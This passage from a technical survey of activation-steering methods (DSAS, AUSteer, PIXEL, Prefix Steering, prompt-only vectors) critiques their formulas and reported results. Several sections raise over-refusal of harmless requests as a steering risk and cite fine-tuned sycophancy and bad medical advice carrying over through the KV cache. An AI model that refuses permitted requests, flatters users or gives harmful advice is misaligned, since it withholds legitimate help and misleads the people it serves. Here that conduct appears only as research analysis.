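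| Token-level gate | Dimension gates | Toxicity, Gemma-3 4B | Toxicity, Qwen-3 1.7B | Concepts, Gemma-3 4B | Concepts, Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | none | 6.52 | 6.42 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| CAST | none | 3.70 | 3.56 | 64.66 | 66.78 |
| CAST | both | 2.14 | 2.12 | 49.45 | 61.35 |
| DSAS | none | 3.52 | 4.06 | 67.96 | 66.38 |
| DSAS | offline | 2.06 | 3.18 | 71.28 | 63.94 |
| DSAS | running | 1.26 | 1.86 | 56.20 | 60.36 |
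| DSAS | both | 0.48 | 2.32 | 53.05 | 59.24 |

Using both tests worked better than the token-level gate in every case, and most of the gain came from the running test. A simpler running test, which opened whenever a value lay within 2.5 standard deviations of the source average, did worse in all eight settings. The simpler test also opens on values typical of both groups.

The headline result is a fall in toxicity from 3.52% to 0.48% on Gemma. The researchers chose the offline threshold of 7 on this same setting, but that choice explains little of the gain, since the worst threshold they tried still gave 0.70%. However, using both tests also took up more of the permitted increase in perplexity, which reached 16.54, compared with 15.76 for DSAS alone. The running test alone provides better evidence that selecting dimensions reduces side effects, because it lowered toxicity to 1.26% with a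 perplexity of 15.29, below that of DSAS alone.

The dimension gates can't replace the token-level gate. The toxicity experiment used 5,000 examples of each kind, so a dimension needed an AUROC of only just over 0.54 to pass the offline test. If such a dimension's two distributions have equal spread, about 47% of its non-toxic values still fall on the toxic side of the midpoint. On harmless text, the running test would still allow steering in many of these dimensions, and only the token-level gate would limit its strength.

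AUSteer selects dimensions too, but has no gate that closes when an input needs no steering. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, compare each dimension's value in matched correct and incorrect answers, and count how often the correct answer has the higher value. They rank dimensions by how consistent the difference is, select at most 100, and rescale each one:

$$x'_i = x_i + \gamma_i x_i$$

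The coefficient $\gamma_i$ is positive if the correct answer usually has the higher value and negative if it usually has the lower one. Its magnitude is the strength times the share of pairs that follow the more common order. The change is zero when $x_i = 0$, but a zero value doesn't necessarily mean that the input is harmless or the answer correct. The rule can also push a value in the wrong direction. If a dimension averages −1 in correct answers and −3 in incorrect ones, $\gamma_i$ is positive, and with $\gamma_i = 0.5$ the rule moves −1 to −1.5, closer to the incorrect answers.

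On Gemma 2 9B, AUSteer raised average accuracy on five reasoning and mathematics tests from 78.2% to 84.0%, compared with 82.1% for the best competing method. Choosing dimensions at random gave 79.1%, so the selection accounts for most of the gain. In a smaller test on Llama 2 7B, steering one dimension of an attention head raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 70.5% to 74.5%, while steering all 128 dimensions of the head gave 73.7%. A few well-chosen dimensions can therefore be enough to produce the intended effect, but these scores don't measure what happens to unrelated inputs, where AUSteer would rescale the same dimensions.

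## Choosing injection positions before deployment

AUSteer selects its dimensions offline and then rescales them on every input. *PIXEL* also selects its layers and token positions offline. It uses a set of examples to find where steering works best, then steers at that site for every later input. It calculates the steering strength separately for each activation.

### A direction from the end of the prompt

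PIXEL builds its steering direction from pairs of prompts that contain the same question with opposite instructions. For truthfulness, one prompt might tell the model to rely on verified facts, while the other encourages the opposite. Neither prompt contains an answer, unlike the multiple-choice pairs in contrastive activation addition. The method tries candidate instructions on a few examples and keeps those that consistently improve the score.

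For each pair, it subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's in two ways. One view uses only the last prompt token, which has the most direct influence on the first word of the answer. The other averages over the last tenth of the prompt, with a minimum of three tokens and a maximum of eight. PIXEL pools the differences from both views, uses PCA to find their two main directions, and adds these together:

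$$v = v_1 + v_2$$

PCA does not determine the sign of each direction, which matters more than usual here. Because $v_1$ and $v_2$ are orthogonal and equally long, $v_1 - v_2$ is orthogonal to $v_1 + v_2$, so getting one sign wrong would produce a steering vector with no component along the intended one. The description of the method gives no rule for choosing the signs. Grant and Wang (2026), who ran a simplified version of PIXEL in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, report that the original tunes an automatic sign flip for each benchmark.

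### Scanning for a site

The scan chooses the layers first and the token position afterwards:

1. Score the unsteered model on a set of examples.
2. For each layer in turn, steer only that layer at the last prompt token and score the model again.
3. Take the layer with the largest gain, together with any unbroken run of layers around it that also showed a gain.
4. Steer all the chosen layers at once, trying the last prompt token, the token before it and the token after it. Keep the best of the three.
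5. Use these layers and this position for the whole test set.

A model with $L$ layers needs $L + 4$ evaluations: one without steering, one for each layer and one for each of the three positions. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B have 32 layers and need 36 evaluations, while Qwen2 7B has 28 layers and needs 32. Each evaluation covers the whole example set. Testing every contiguous range of layers at all three positions would take 1,584 steered evaluations on a 32-layer model.

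The shortcut can miss good sites, because a layer that works only at another token will fail in step 2 and step 4 never reconsiders it. Step 3 also accepts any gain above zero. A layer where steering makes no real difference will beat the baseline nearly half the time by chance, so the run can select layers that contribute only side effects. MERA guards against this by requiring a minimum improvement, but PIXEL doesn't. PIXEL's scan also uses only the target score, so it can't select a slightly less effective site that does much less damage to a control set.

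Most of the search is over layers. The three candidate positions are adjacent, and one of them is the first token of the answer.

### The smallest push that reaches a target angle

PIXEL sets the strength by asking how far it must push an activation before the result points sufficiently in the steering direction. Let $u$ be the steering direction with length 1 and $c$ the length of the steering vector, so that $v = cu$. The activation $h$ has a component $a$ along $u$ and a remainder of length $B$ at right angles to it:

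$$a = h \cdot u, \qquad B = \sqrt{|h|^2 - a^2}$$

Adding $\alpha v$ changes the component along $u$ to $a + \alpha c$ and leaves the remainder alone. The cosine between the steered activation and $u$ is therefore

$$\frac{a + \alpha c}{\sqrt{(a + \alpha c)^2 + B^2}}$$

This rises steadily with $\alpha$. Setting it equal to the target $s$ gives $a + \alpha c = Bs/\sqrt{1 - s^2}$, and so the smallest sufficient strength is

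$$\alpha = \max\left(0, \; \frac{1}{c}\left[\frac{Bs}{\sqrt{1 - s^2}} - a\right]\right)$$

Taking the maximum with zero leaves activations that already meet the target unchanged. *PIXEL* includes another term to prevent a negative component along $u$, but reaching a positive target cosine already ensures this.

Take an activation of length 10 with $a = 2$, so that $B \approx 9.80$, and a steering vector of length 5.

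| Target cosine $s$ | Strength $\alpha$ | Length of the push | Length after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.07 | 5.3 | 12.2 |
| 0.85 | 2.76 | 13.8 | 18.6 |
| 0.90 | 3.65 | 18.2 | 22.5 |

PIXEL's experiments used targets of 0.85 and 0.9, and at both, the "smallest" push in the example is longer than the activation. The same is true of any activation at right angles to the steering direction. The push is 1.6 times the activation's length at 0.85 and 2.1 times at 0.9, whatever the length of the steering vector.

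A push this large shrinks the activation's original content, because every attention and feed-forward module in these models rescales the activation to a standard length before using it. Steering to 0.85 reduces the component perpendicular to $u$ from 98% of the activation's length to 53%.

The printed algorithm contains an error that would weaken the effect. It calculates $\alpha$ for the full vector $v$ but then adds $\alpha$ times the unit vector $u$. Since $v_1 + v_2$ has length $\sqrt{2}$ in this example, a target cosine of 0.85 would give only 0.77. An implementation should add $\alpha v$ instead.

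The formula can also act as a gate, because the strength is zero once the cosine reaches $s$. But with $s$ at 0.85, well above CAST's useful thresholds, the cosine would almost never reach it, so PIXEL steers nearly every prompt. For activations of equal length, it pushes hardest on those that show the least of the target property. A mathematics problem may well get a stronger push towards truthfulness than a question about a common myth. PIXEL protects unrelated prompts mainly by steering few tokens.

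### Smallest by which measure?

The rule finds the smallest push that reaches a chosen cosine, and a change in behaviour may need much less. On Llama 3 8B, PIXEL's scores stayed stable as the target varied from 0.6 to 1.0, although in the example above 0.6 takes only 39% of the push that 0.85 does. Mistral did worse at the low end. (At exactly 1.0 the formula gives an infinite strength, so that setting needs a cap that the formula doesn't include.)

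Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the steering strength by its effects instead. An operator would first find the strength at which the output degenerates, then choose a lower one that maximizes expression of the concept while keeping cross-entropy within a fixed limit. The same procedure could set PIXEL's target cosine.

*LiSeCo* (2024) had already solved for the strength directly, using linear probes at each layer to derive a closed-form intervention designed to keep text within an allowed region. Unlike In-Distribution Steering, from Vogels and colleagues, PIXEL also sets no upper limit on strength, so its minimum can exceed the maximum that In-Distribution Steering would allow.

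A shorter push can also do more damage than a longer one. In Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, the steering method COAST fixes both the target cosine and the activation's length, and then looks for the result that least disturbs other features. It measures the disturbance as

$$(x - h)^\top \Sigma \, (x - h)$$

where $x$ is the steered activation and $\Sigma$ records which directions ordinary activations use most, and which they tend to use together. If they used all directions equally, the best solution would be to rotate $h$ straight towards the target. PIXEL's steered activation points in exactly the direction that this rotation gives, and differs only in length.

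Suppose that $h = (1, 0, 0)$ and we want to steer it to a cosine of 0.6 with the target direction $(0, 0, 1)$. Suppose also that processing ordinary text depends heavily on an unrelated feature with direction $(0, 0.8, 0.6)$. Rotating $h$ straight toward the target gives $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$, which is 0.63 from $h$ and raises the unrelated feature by 0.36. The point $(0.66, -0.45, 0.6)$ is further from $h$, at 0.82, but reaches the same cosine without changing the unrelated feature.

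On Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell as the average disturbance rose, with a correlation below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. COAST kept up to 20 points more accuracy than ordinary vector addition at the same rate of successful steering. PIXEL's developers expect a smaller push to interfere less with other abilities, but these results show that its direction matters too.

### Correcting the direction for each question

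One global direction won't suit every question equally well, so PIXEL adjusts it at run time. It writes a positive and a negative version of the incoming prompt, runs both through the model and subtracts their activations. It then removes whatever the global directions already cover, scales the rest to length 1 and calls it $\hat{r}$. The corrected vector is

$$\tilde{v} = v + \lambda \rho \, \hat{r}$$

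where $\lambda$ is 1 or −1 and $\rho$ sets the size of the correction. PIXEL then recalculates the strength for $\tilde{v}$.

For example, if $v = (5, 0)$ and the question's own difference is $(4, 3)$, the part of that difference perpendicular to $v$ is $(0, 3)$, so $\hat{r} = (0, 1)$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\rho = 2$, the corrected vector is $(5, 2)$, about 22 degrees from $v$.

The correction doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but it adds two passes through the model for each prompt. Only the site is fixed before deployment, because the direction and strength depend on the input. Someone still has to choose $s$, $\lambda$ and $\rho$, although the method's developers describe it as free of tuning.

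### What the two theorems guarantee

*PIXEL* proves two theorems about the margin, which is the amount by which the steered cosine exceeds the target $s$, or zero if it falls short. One theorem states that the margin is never negative at any steered site, but this is true by definition, even without steering. The useful claim behind the theorem is that the cosine reaches at least $s$, which follows directly from how PIXEL calculates the steering strength.

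The other theorem says how closely the average margin on a test sample matches the average over all such inputs. After dividing by $1 - s$, so that the margin runs from 0 to 1, the two differ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With $n = 200$ examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 0.10. But whenever PIXEL steers, it stops exactly at the target, so the margin is zero. The theorem therefore precisely estimates a number that will usually be close to zero.

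Both theorems guarantee that an activation points in a certain direction at the steered layers, but they don't cover the model's output. Only experiments can show whether the answer becomes more truthful, because that depends on whether the direction controls truthfulness and on how the later layers process it.

### Results on three models

PIXEL's developers tested it on TruthfulQA, on BBQ (questions that invite stereotyped answers), on refusal of harmful requests and on general helpfulness. For TruthfulQA, MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives a true answer the highest probability, and MC2 is the share of probability it assigns to true answers. Other language models judged refusal and helpfulness. Helpfulness is scored from 0 to 4, and all other figures are percentages.

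| Model | Method | MC1 | MC2 | BBQ | Refusal | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Unsteered | 28.7 | 45.0 | 62.5 | 49 | 3.76 |
| | Contrastive activation addition | 29.6 | 47.0 | 64.6 | 49 | 3.77 |
| | ACT | 32.1 | 55.9 | 57.3 | 49 | 3.80 |
| | PIXEL | 46.3 | 60.3 | 69.9 | 53 | 3.88 |
| Qwen2 7B | Unsteered | 27.7 | 48.3 | 64.8 | 38 | 3.51 |
| | Contrastive activation addition | 29.7 | 48.2 | 66.3 | 40 | 3.73 |
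| | ACT | 33.7 | 50.4 | 56.3 | 39 | 3.60 |
| | PIXEL | 37.3 | 55.2 | 73.2 | 66 | 3.94 |
| Mistral 7B | Unsteered | 22.2 | 37.0 | 68.0 | 23 | 3.75 |
| | Contrastive activation addition | 32.2 | 52.5 | 71.2 | 26 | 3.76 |
| | ACT | 24.2 | 47.2 | 55.5 | 23 | 3.35 |
| | PIXEL | 33.8 | 50.7 | 73.6 | 54 | 3.76 |

PIXEL led on every measure for Llama and Qwen. On Mistral, contrastive activation addition did better on MC2, and helpfulness barely moved.

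Grant and Wang report that PIXEL also applies a soft gate to each TruthfulQA question, based on a labelled MC2 score, which can't be computed without knowing which answers are true. If the gate uses the test questions' labels, the TruthfulQA scores overstate what PIXEL could do in deployment, where no labels exist.

On Mistral, PIXEL more than doubled refusals of harmful requests, but its evaluation didn't measure refusals of harmless ones. Over-refusal is an obvious risk because PIXEL's strength formula brings harmless prompts to the same target cosine as harmful ones.

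They did test general ability, and found no losses:

| Model | Method | RACE (reading) | MMLU | OpenBookQA (science) | GLUE (language understanding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Unsteered | 67.1 | 65.5 | 55.6 | 72.6 |
| | PIXEL | 69.0 | 66.8 | 55.6 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | Unsteered | 62.5 | 69.5 | 60.6 | 82.5 |
| | PIXEL | 62.5 | 71.8 | 62.5 | 87.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Unsteered | 67.8 | 61.8 | 60.2 | 68.1 |
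| | PIXEL | 69.7 | 66.4 | 64.1 | 68.1 |

PIXEL raised accuracy in nine of the twelve comparisons and left it unchanged in three, whereas inference-time intervention lowered Llama's MMLU score from 65.5% to 54.6%. But a seven-point gain on GLUE is strange for steering that was supposed to leave these tasks alone. The developers don't specify which steering direction was active, or whether they scanned for a new site on each benchmark. If they did rescan, the table shows that PIXEL can improve a task it targets, not that it leaves other tasks undisturbed.

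### Separating position from strength

Three ablations each remove one part of PIXEL. Using only the last-token view to build the direction lowered Llama's MC1 score from 46.8% to 32.0%, most of the way back to the unsteered 28.7%. The drops on Qwen and Mistral were 5.9 and 2.9 points. Small differences mean little here because the full method's scores vary between experiments. For example, its MC2 score on Qwen is 59.2% in this ablation and 55.2% in the main results.

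Removing the per-question correction most clearly affected helpfulness, which fell to 3.77 on Llama, 3.51 on Qwen and 3.64 on Mistral, compared with 3.76, 3.51 and 3.75 without steering. Steering at a well-chosen site with the global direction alone therefore left helpfulness almost unchanged on Llama and Qwen and slightly reduced it on Mistral, so the whole gain depended on the extra passes at run time. For refusal on Qwen, however, the global direction alone produced most of the gain, raising the rate from 38% to 60%, compared with 66% with the correction.

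In the remaining ablation, the developers replaced the calculated strength with a constant of 1. Llama's MC1 score fell to 35.2%, and Qwen's refusal rate fell to 42%. The developers attribute the difference to the adaptive strength. But the constant version steered "across all positions and layers", so it changed both the site and the strength, and either change could have caused the drops. A constant of 1 may also have been far too weak. It moves an activation by about 1.4 units before any per-question correction, while the formula would move an activation of length 10 by about 14 units. The developers didn't try other constants, and no ablation changes the site while keeping the strength rule. The experiments therefore don't show how much the position scan contributes.

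Comparing positions at the same strength wouldn't be fair either. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the strength at which steering with a difference-of-means vector made most responses incoherent.

| Steered tokens | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
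| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

At strength 3, steering every token has reached its limit, while steering the last prompt token uses at most 6% of its range. A fair comparison would hold the direction and layers fixed and sweep the strength separately for each injection position.

Grant and Wang's run of PIXEL gives some evidence about the strength rule without the scan. They steered the last three to eight prompt tokens at one layer, using one global direction for casual versus formal style and no per-question correction. They then counted how often the text still contained the right fact, across 1,000 facts per model.

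| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIXEL, simplified | 21.1 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7 | 27.2 | 31.7 |
| Random direction | 4.2 | 36.0 | 39.4 |

PIXEL preserved more facts than contrastive activation addition on all three models, but it clearly beat a random direction only on Llama 2. The task also required changing the style, and the experiment gives little evidence of how well each method did that. Any change in the output counted as a change of style, so every method scored 100%, including the random direction.

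*You Only Pass Once* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of position. With the same cap on the size of each push, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 65.5% on a test of plausible explanations when steered at the last token and 71.1% when steered at five spread-out positions. Replacing the learned strength with a constant changed accuracy by only 0.26 points. Steering at five positions also applies more steering in total than steering at one, so the gain may partly reflect the amount of steering. Still, the result suggests that PIXEL's search over three neighbouring candidates is too narrow. In a separate run, steering at three positions achieved 94% of the gain from five.

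## Steering only the first few tokens

PIXEL scores candidate positions to decide where to steer. Prefix Steering fixes the starting position and varies how long the steering lasts. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, begin at the final prompt token, steer $k$ consecutive positions and then stop:

$$g_t = 1 \;\text{ if }\; 0 \le t < k, \qquad g_t = 0 \;\text{ if }\; t \ge k$$

Here $t = 0$ is the final prompt token. Setting $k = 1$ steers only that token, and $k = 5$ steers it and the first four generated tokens. The model generates the rest without steering. In a 500-token answer, $k = 5$ changes about 1% of the positions that steering throughout the response would change.

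### How a brief push can last

When a model processes a token, it stores the token's keys and values from every layer in the KV cache. The keys help determine how much later tokens attend to this one, and the values are the information they receive from it. Steering the final prompt token at layer 15 changes its stored keys and values at every layer above 15. These changes last for the rest of the response and can affect every later token through attention.

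The effect of steering can also persist through the text the model generates. In one of Zhu and Zhu's examples, they steered only the final prompt token of a request for drug-synthesis instructions, and the model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. After "Sorry", a refusal is the likely continuation with or without steering.

Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the attention route from the text route. A further experiment could keep the opening words of a steered response, restore the original keys and values, and check whether the behaviour continues.

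The clearest evidence for the attention route comes from fine-tuning. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 behaviours. They then had each original model generate an answer from the fine-tuned model's cached prompt. Because the original model generated every word, including the first, any fine-tuned behaviour had to start from the cached prompt.

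Conventions such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests mostly carried over, although writing in lower case reached only about 48% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Dispositions such as sycophancy and giving bad medical advice carried over substantially, but in some cases only when the answer's cache also came from the fine-tuned model. Skills such as extracting records as JSON generally didn't carry over. This suggests that changing the prompt's representation can trigger behavior the model is already capable of, but can't add a skill it lacks.

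For the dispositions, copying the whole prompt's cache had a much larger effect than copying all of it except the final token. Loos and Eberle also copied the cache one token at a time and compared the models' predictions on identical text, so differences in the text could not explain the results. Predictions shifted most when they copied the cache at a few tokens in the system prompt and the chat template (the fixed markers around each turn), while the user's own words made little difference. However, fine-tuning alters how the model processes the whole prompt at many layers, so a single vector at one layer may have a weaker lasting effect.

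The trace that later tokens draw on in Prefix Steering may contain the steering vector itself, judging by an experiment in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026). The experiment added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving everything the model had computed in between. For all 14 steering directions, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, at about block 22 or later in Qwen and 18 or later in Llama. For most of the network, then, the effect depended on the added vector still being there. The experiment followed the effect across layers, not across tokens, so it is only indirect evidence about Prefix Steering.

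Operators can also influence a whole response with a single direct edit to the cache. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) let the model process the prompt, added vectors to one token's stored keys and values at every layer, and then let the model generate the response without further intervention. They built the vectors by contrasting prompts whose worked examples included reasoning with prompts whose examples gave only answers. Accuracy rose in 20 of 24 comparisons across six models and four reasoning benchmarks, but never by more than 5 points.

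Belitsky and colleagues argue that steering at every step is unstable because the effects compound, since each new token is steered directly and also attends to earlier tokens that were already steered. But Gao and colleagues found that responses became incoherent at the same strength whether they steered every output token or only the last prompt token, which doesn't fit this explanation well. Compounding may still reduce accuracy well before the text becomes incoherent.

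A brief push can have a much larger effect when it changes how the model approaches a problem. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) strengthened an SAE feature linked to reasoning at the first generation step only. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3% without a prompt to reason step by step, close to the 79.3% it reached with one. The average answer grew from 17 tokens to 83. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy barely changed (28.7% to 28.2%), but prompting for steps didn't help there either. A natural explanation for the mathematics result is that the generated text carries the effect forward, since a model that has started writing out a calculation tends to continue it.

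### Imitating an added prompt token

Zhu and Zhu started from the observation that a prompt acts only at the beginning but still guides the whole response. They asked whether changing an existing token could have the same effect as adding a new one.

An attention head outputs a weighted average of the values $v_i$ of the tokens it can see. The weights depend on the current token's query $q$ and the other tokens' keys $k_i$:

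$$o = \frac{\sum_i a_i v_i}{\sum_i a_i}, \qquad a_i = \exp\left(\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the key. An extra prompt token $p$ adds its own weight and value to these sums. To imitate it, the operator can change the last existing token $t$ until it contributes as much as both tokens together:

$$a'_t = a_t + a_p, \qquad v'_t = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

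For example, suppose the last token has weight 3 and value 2, the extra prompt token has weight 1 and value 6, and all other tokens together have weight 4 and an average value of 1. With the extra token, the head outputs $(4 + 6 + 6)/8 = 2$. Without it, the output is $10/7$, or about 1.43. Giving the last token weight 4 and value 3 brings the output back to $(4 + 12)/8 = 2$.

A single added vector has to produce the desired changes in both the token's value and its attention weight. Zhu and Zhu prove that such a vector exists whenever some direction alters the weight but not the value. They choose one part of the vector to set the value, then add enough of that direction to set the weight.

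The proof covers one head at one layer. It holds the query and the rest of the context fixed, and leaves out positional encoding and normalisation. A real layer has many heads, and the same vector would have to work for all of them. Zhu and Zhu construct a two-head example in which each head can be matched separately but no single vector matches both.

The query also changes with each generated token. The match still holds if the change doesn't affect the relevant attention scores. Otherwise, the error is at most proportional to how far the query has moved in the directions that affect those scores. With more prompt tokens or more steered positions, the vector has more scores to preserve. In 100 examples on OLMo 3 7B, using the model's actual attention with normalisation and positional encoding, the errors tended to grow with the number of tokens.

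This doesn't prove that steering and prompting are equivalent in free generation, because the contexts differ as soon as the steered model writes a different word from the prompted one. The matching vector also depends on the prompt and context, whereas an ordinary steering vector is the same for every input. Zhu and Zhu found some alignment between the two kinds of vector, with positive cosine similarity at every layer they checked. Their theorem also has a version for many steered tokens, so the existence of a match isn't itself a reason to stop after one. The main evidence for stopping early comes from the behavioural experiments.

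### Trading positions for strength

If an operator steers fewer positions, how much harder does each push have to be? Zhu and Zhu derive a rule for one attention head. Suppose the operator would have steered a set of positions $S$ at strength $\lambda$, and now wants to steer only position $j$ in that set. The matching strength is

$$\beta^* = \lambda \, \frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

that is, $\lambda$ times the total attention weight on the steered positions, divided by the weight on the single position. Four equally weighted positions at strength 0.1 can be replaced by one at 0.4. If there are two positions with a quarter and three quarters of the weight, using only the lighter one takes $4\lambda$, while using only the heavier one takes about $1.33\lambda$.

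The rule is meant to keep the total effect of steering the same, since each steered position contributes in proportion to its attention weight. It is exact if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged. In practice the vector changes the keys as well as the values, and the possible error grows with that change. Zhu and Zhu compared steering 128 tokens at strength 0.1 with steering one token at various strengths, and $\beta^*$ gave the smallest average error in the head's output. If the attention weights had been equal, $\beta^*$ would have been 12.8.

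Concentrating the push on one token can do more damage than spreading it out, even if the head's output is the same. Under the quadratic law from Taimeskhanov and colleagues, which holds only for weak steering, four pushes of 0.1 do $4 \times 0.1^2 = 0.04$ units of damage and one push of 0.4 does 0.16. Steering a single token therefore reduces damage only if the behaviour needs much less than $\beta^*$, for example because the first word determines the rest. Zhu and Zhu don't use $\beta^*$ to choose strengths in their behavioural tests. The rule also leaves out the effect of repeated pushes on later representations, and imitating full steering exactly might bring back its side effects.

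### Short prefixes against longer schedules

Zhu and Zhu tested Prefix Steering on Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B. They took difference-of-means vectors from the final prompt token and steered either by adding the vector or by using COAST, which rotates the activation to a chosen angle.

| Task | What counts as success | Test of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusing a harmful request or replying harmlessly | MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU |
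| Sentiment | A clearly positive response | MMLU-Pro |
| Politeness | A clearly courteous response | MMLU-Pro |
| Boxed answer | Ending with the answer in a LaTeX box | Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems |
| Plain answer | Ending with the answer in plain text | Accuracy on MATH-500 |

They used 50 held-out examples to choose each layer and strength, picking the most successful setting that kept at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability score. For additive steering, they tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the typical length of an activation.

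Steering only the first one or five tokens often kept much of the control that full steering achieved and generally preserved more capability, though full steering gave the strongest control in some cases. On OLMo 3 7B, steering five tokens instead of one strengthened control but somewhat reduced capability. Extending the safety steering beyond a short prefix made that model only modestly safer and lowered its MMLU-Pro accuracy further. Zhu and Zhu plot these results instead of tabulating them, so the size of the gains is harder to establish than the general pattern.

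The tenfold steps between strengths may have put full steering at a disadvantage. If its best strength were 0.3, the nearest values tested would have been 0.1, which is too weak, and 1, which is too damaging. Gao and colleagues' limits show that steering a single token works over a wider range of strengths, so a coarse search is less likely to miss that range.

Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control on safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the results for the two answer formats differ because the models already tend to box mathematical answers, so only a request for plain text has to override that tendency.

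The formatting tasks are the best evidence that brief steering does more than change the opening words. The model could write up to 4,096 tokens, and only the last line counted toward the score, yet steering the start of the response still affected that line's format. Zhu and Zhu built the vector by subtracting activations for problems without the formatting instruction from activations for the same problems with it, so the steering may act as a compressed instruction that stays available through attention. The effect could also pass through the generated text, if the style of the reasoning contains hints about the final format.

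On OLMo 3 7B they also compared short prefixes with steering that fades. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) had proposed a decaying strength to reduce the repetition that constant steering causes. Zhu and Zhu tried a linear decay and an exponential one:

$$c_t = c_0 \, e^{-t/128}$$

This exponential schedule fades slowly, keeping 96% of its initial strength after five tokens and 37% after 128. It therefore resembles full steering for much of a typical answer. A faster decay might have behaved more like steering only a short prefix.

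The two adaptive policies were Dynamic Activation Composition, which sets the strength from how much a trial push would change the next-token distribution, and ACT, which sets it with a probe. Most of ACT's original gain on LLaMA-7B came from using several vectors, but Zhu and Zhu gave it a single fixed one, so their comparison tests only its rule for setting strength. Full steering and the other policies gave more control than short prefixes in several settings, but none consistently improved both control and capability. A fixed cutoff is simpler than any adaptive policy because it needs no probe or trial push.

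The safety test used only harmful requests. MMLU-Pro would show if the model refused exam questions, but it provides little evidence about how the model handles harmless requests that sound dangerous. Prefix Steering has no gate that checks the prompt, so it also pushes the model towards refusing these requests when it chooses its first word.

### Training vectors for the prompt alone

Zhu and Zhu took vectors built in the ordinary way and applied them briefly. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained what they call a prompt-only steering vector (PrOSV) for use at a few prompt positions. For each concept, they used 72 ordinary instructions with answers that another model had written to include the concept. They added the vector at the chosen prompt tokens and trained it to make those answers more likely, keeping the language model's weights fixed.

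Operators normally pick a vector's strength after training. A common procedure samples ten responses at each of 14 strengths, or 140 responses per concept. Bao and colleagues learn the strength $\alpha$ and the direction $v$ together, so the trained vector is ready to use. Each training step changes the push by

$$\Delta(\alpha v) = (\Delta \alpha) \, v + \alpha \, (\Delta v) + (\Delta \alpha)(\Delta v)$$

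If one of these terms grows without bound as models get wider, training becomes unstable. If one shrinks towards zero, either the strength or the direction barely changes during training. Bao and colleagues show that, for activations with $n$ dimensions, both problems go away when the initial size of $\alpha$ is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ and that of the entries of $v$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, with learning rates that scale in the same way. For $n = 2{,}500$ and proportionality constants of 1, $\alpha$ starts at 50 and the entries of $v$ at about 0.02, so each coordinate of the push is about 1.

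The constants still need tuning, and the results are sensitive to them, but one search per model and layer is enough for every later concept. The table gives AxBench scores, which combine concept expression, relevance to the instruction and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Every token, strength chosen afterwards | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
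| Every token, strength learned jointly | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Prompt-only | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Prompt-only, trained on preferences | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

On Qwen, learning the strength jointly and restricting the positions each contributed about half of the rise from 0.798 to 1.049. The split was similar on Gemma 2 9B, but on Gemma 2 2B most of the gain came from joint training. The training objective in the last row also shows the model answers that lack the concept and teaches it to prefer answers that include the concept. Prompting was still clearly better on Gemma 2 9B.

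Steering the first two and last two tokens of the prompt worked best. Steering the whole prompt made the models express the concept most strongly but gave the lowest overall score on two of the three, and steering eight tokens did no better than steering four. Bao (2026) points out in *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* that these four tokens mostly belong to the chat template, so they are nearly the same in every prompt. This fits Loos and Eberle's finding that fine-tuning concentrates its influence at tokens that never change between training examples.

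In an example from Bao, steering every token with a vector for video and multimedia made a Gemma model describe a printed book as if it contained videos. With prompt-only steering, the model said that the book's ideas often serve as a basis for videos, which mentions the concept without misdescribing the book.

The capability tests used short versions of MMLU and GSM8K, with five worked examples in each prompt. In a separate test, the user's prompt told the model to avoid the concept, and the score measured how well steering overrode that request. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 32B with preference training, averaged over 50 concepts:

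| Method | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | Steering score when told to avoid the concept (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 74.0 | 97.0 | – |
| Prompt | 63.8 | 93.4 | 0.125 |
| Every token, full strength | 39.2 | 6.9 | 0.925 |
| Every token, 80% strength | 49.0 | 25.9 | 0.716 |
| Every token, 50% strength | 62.1 | 77.6 | 0.141 |
| Prompt-only | 59.2 | 79.2 | 0.775 |

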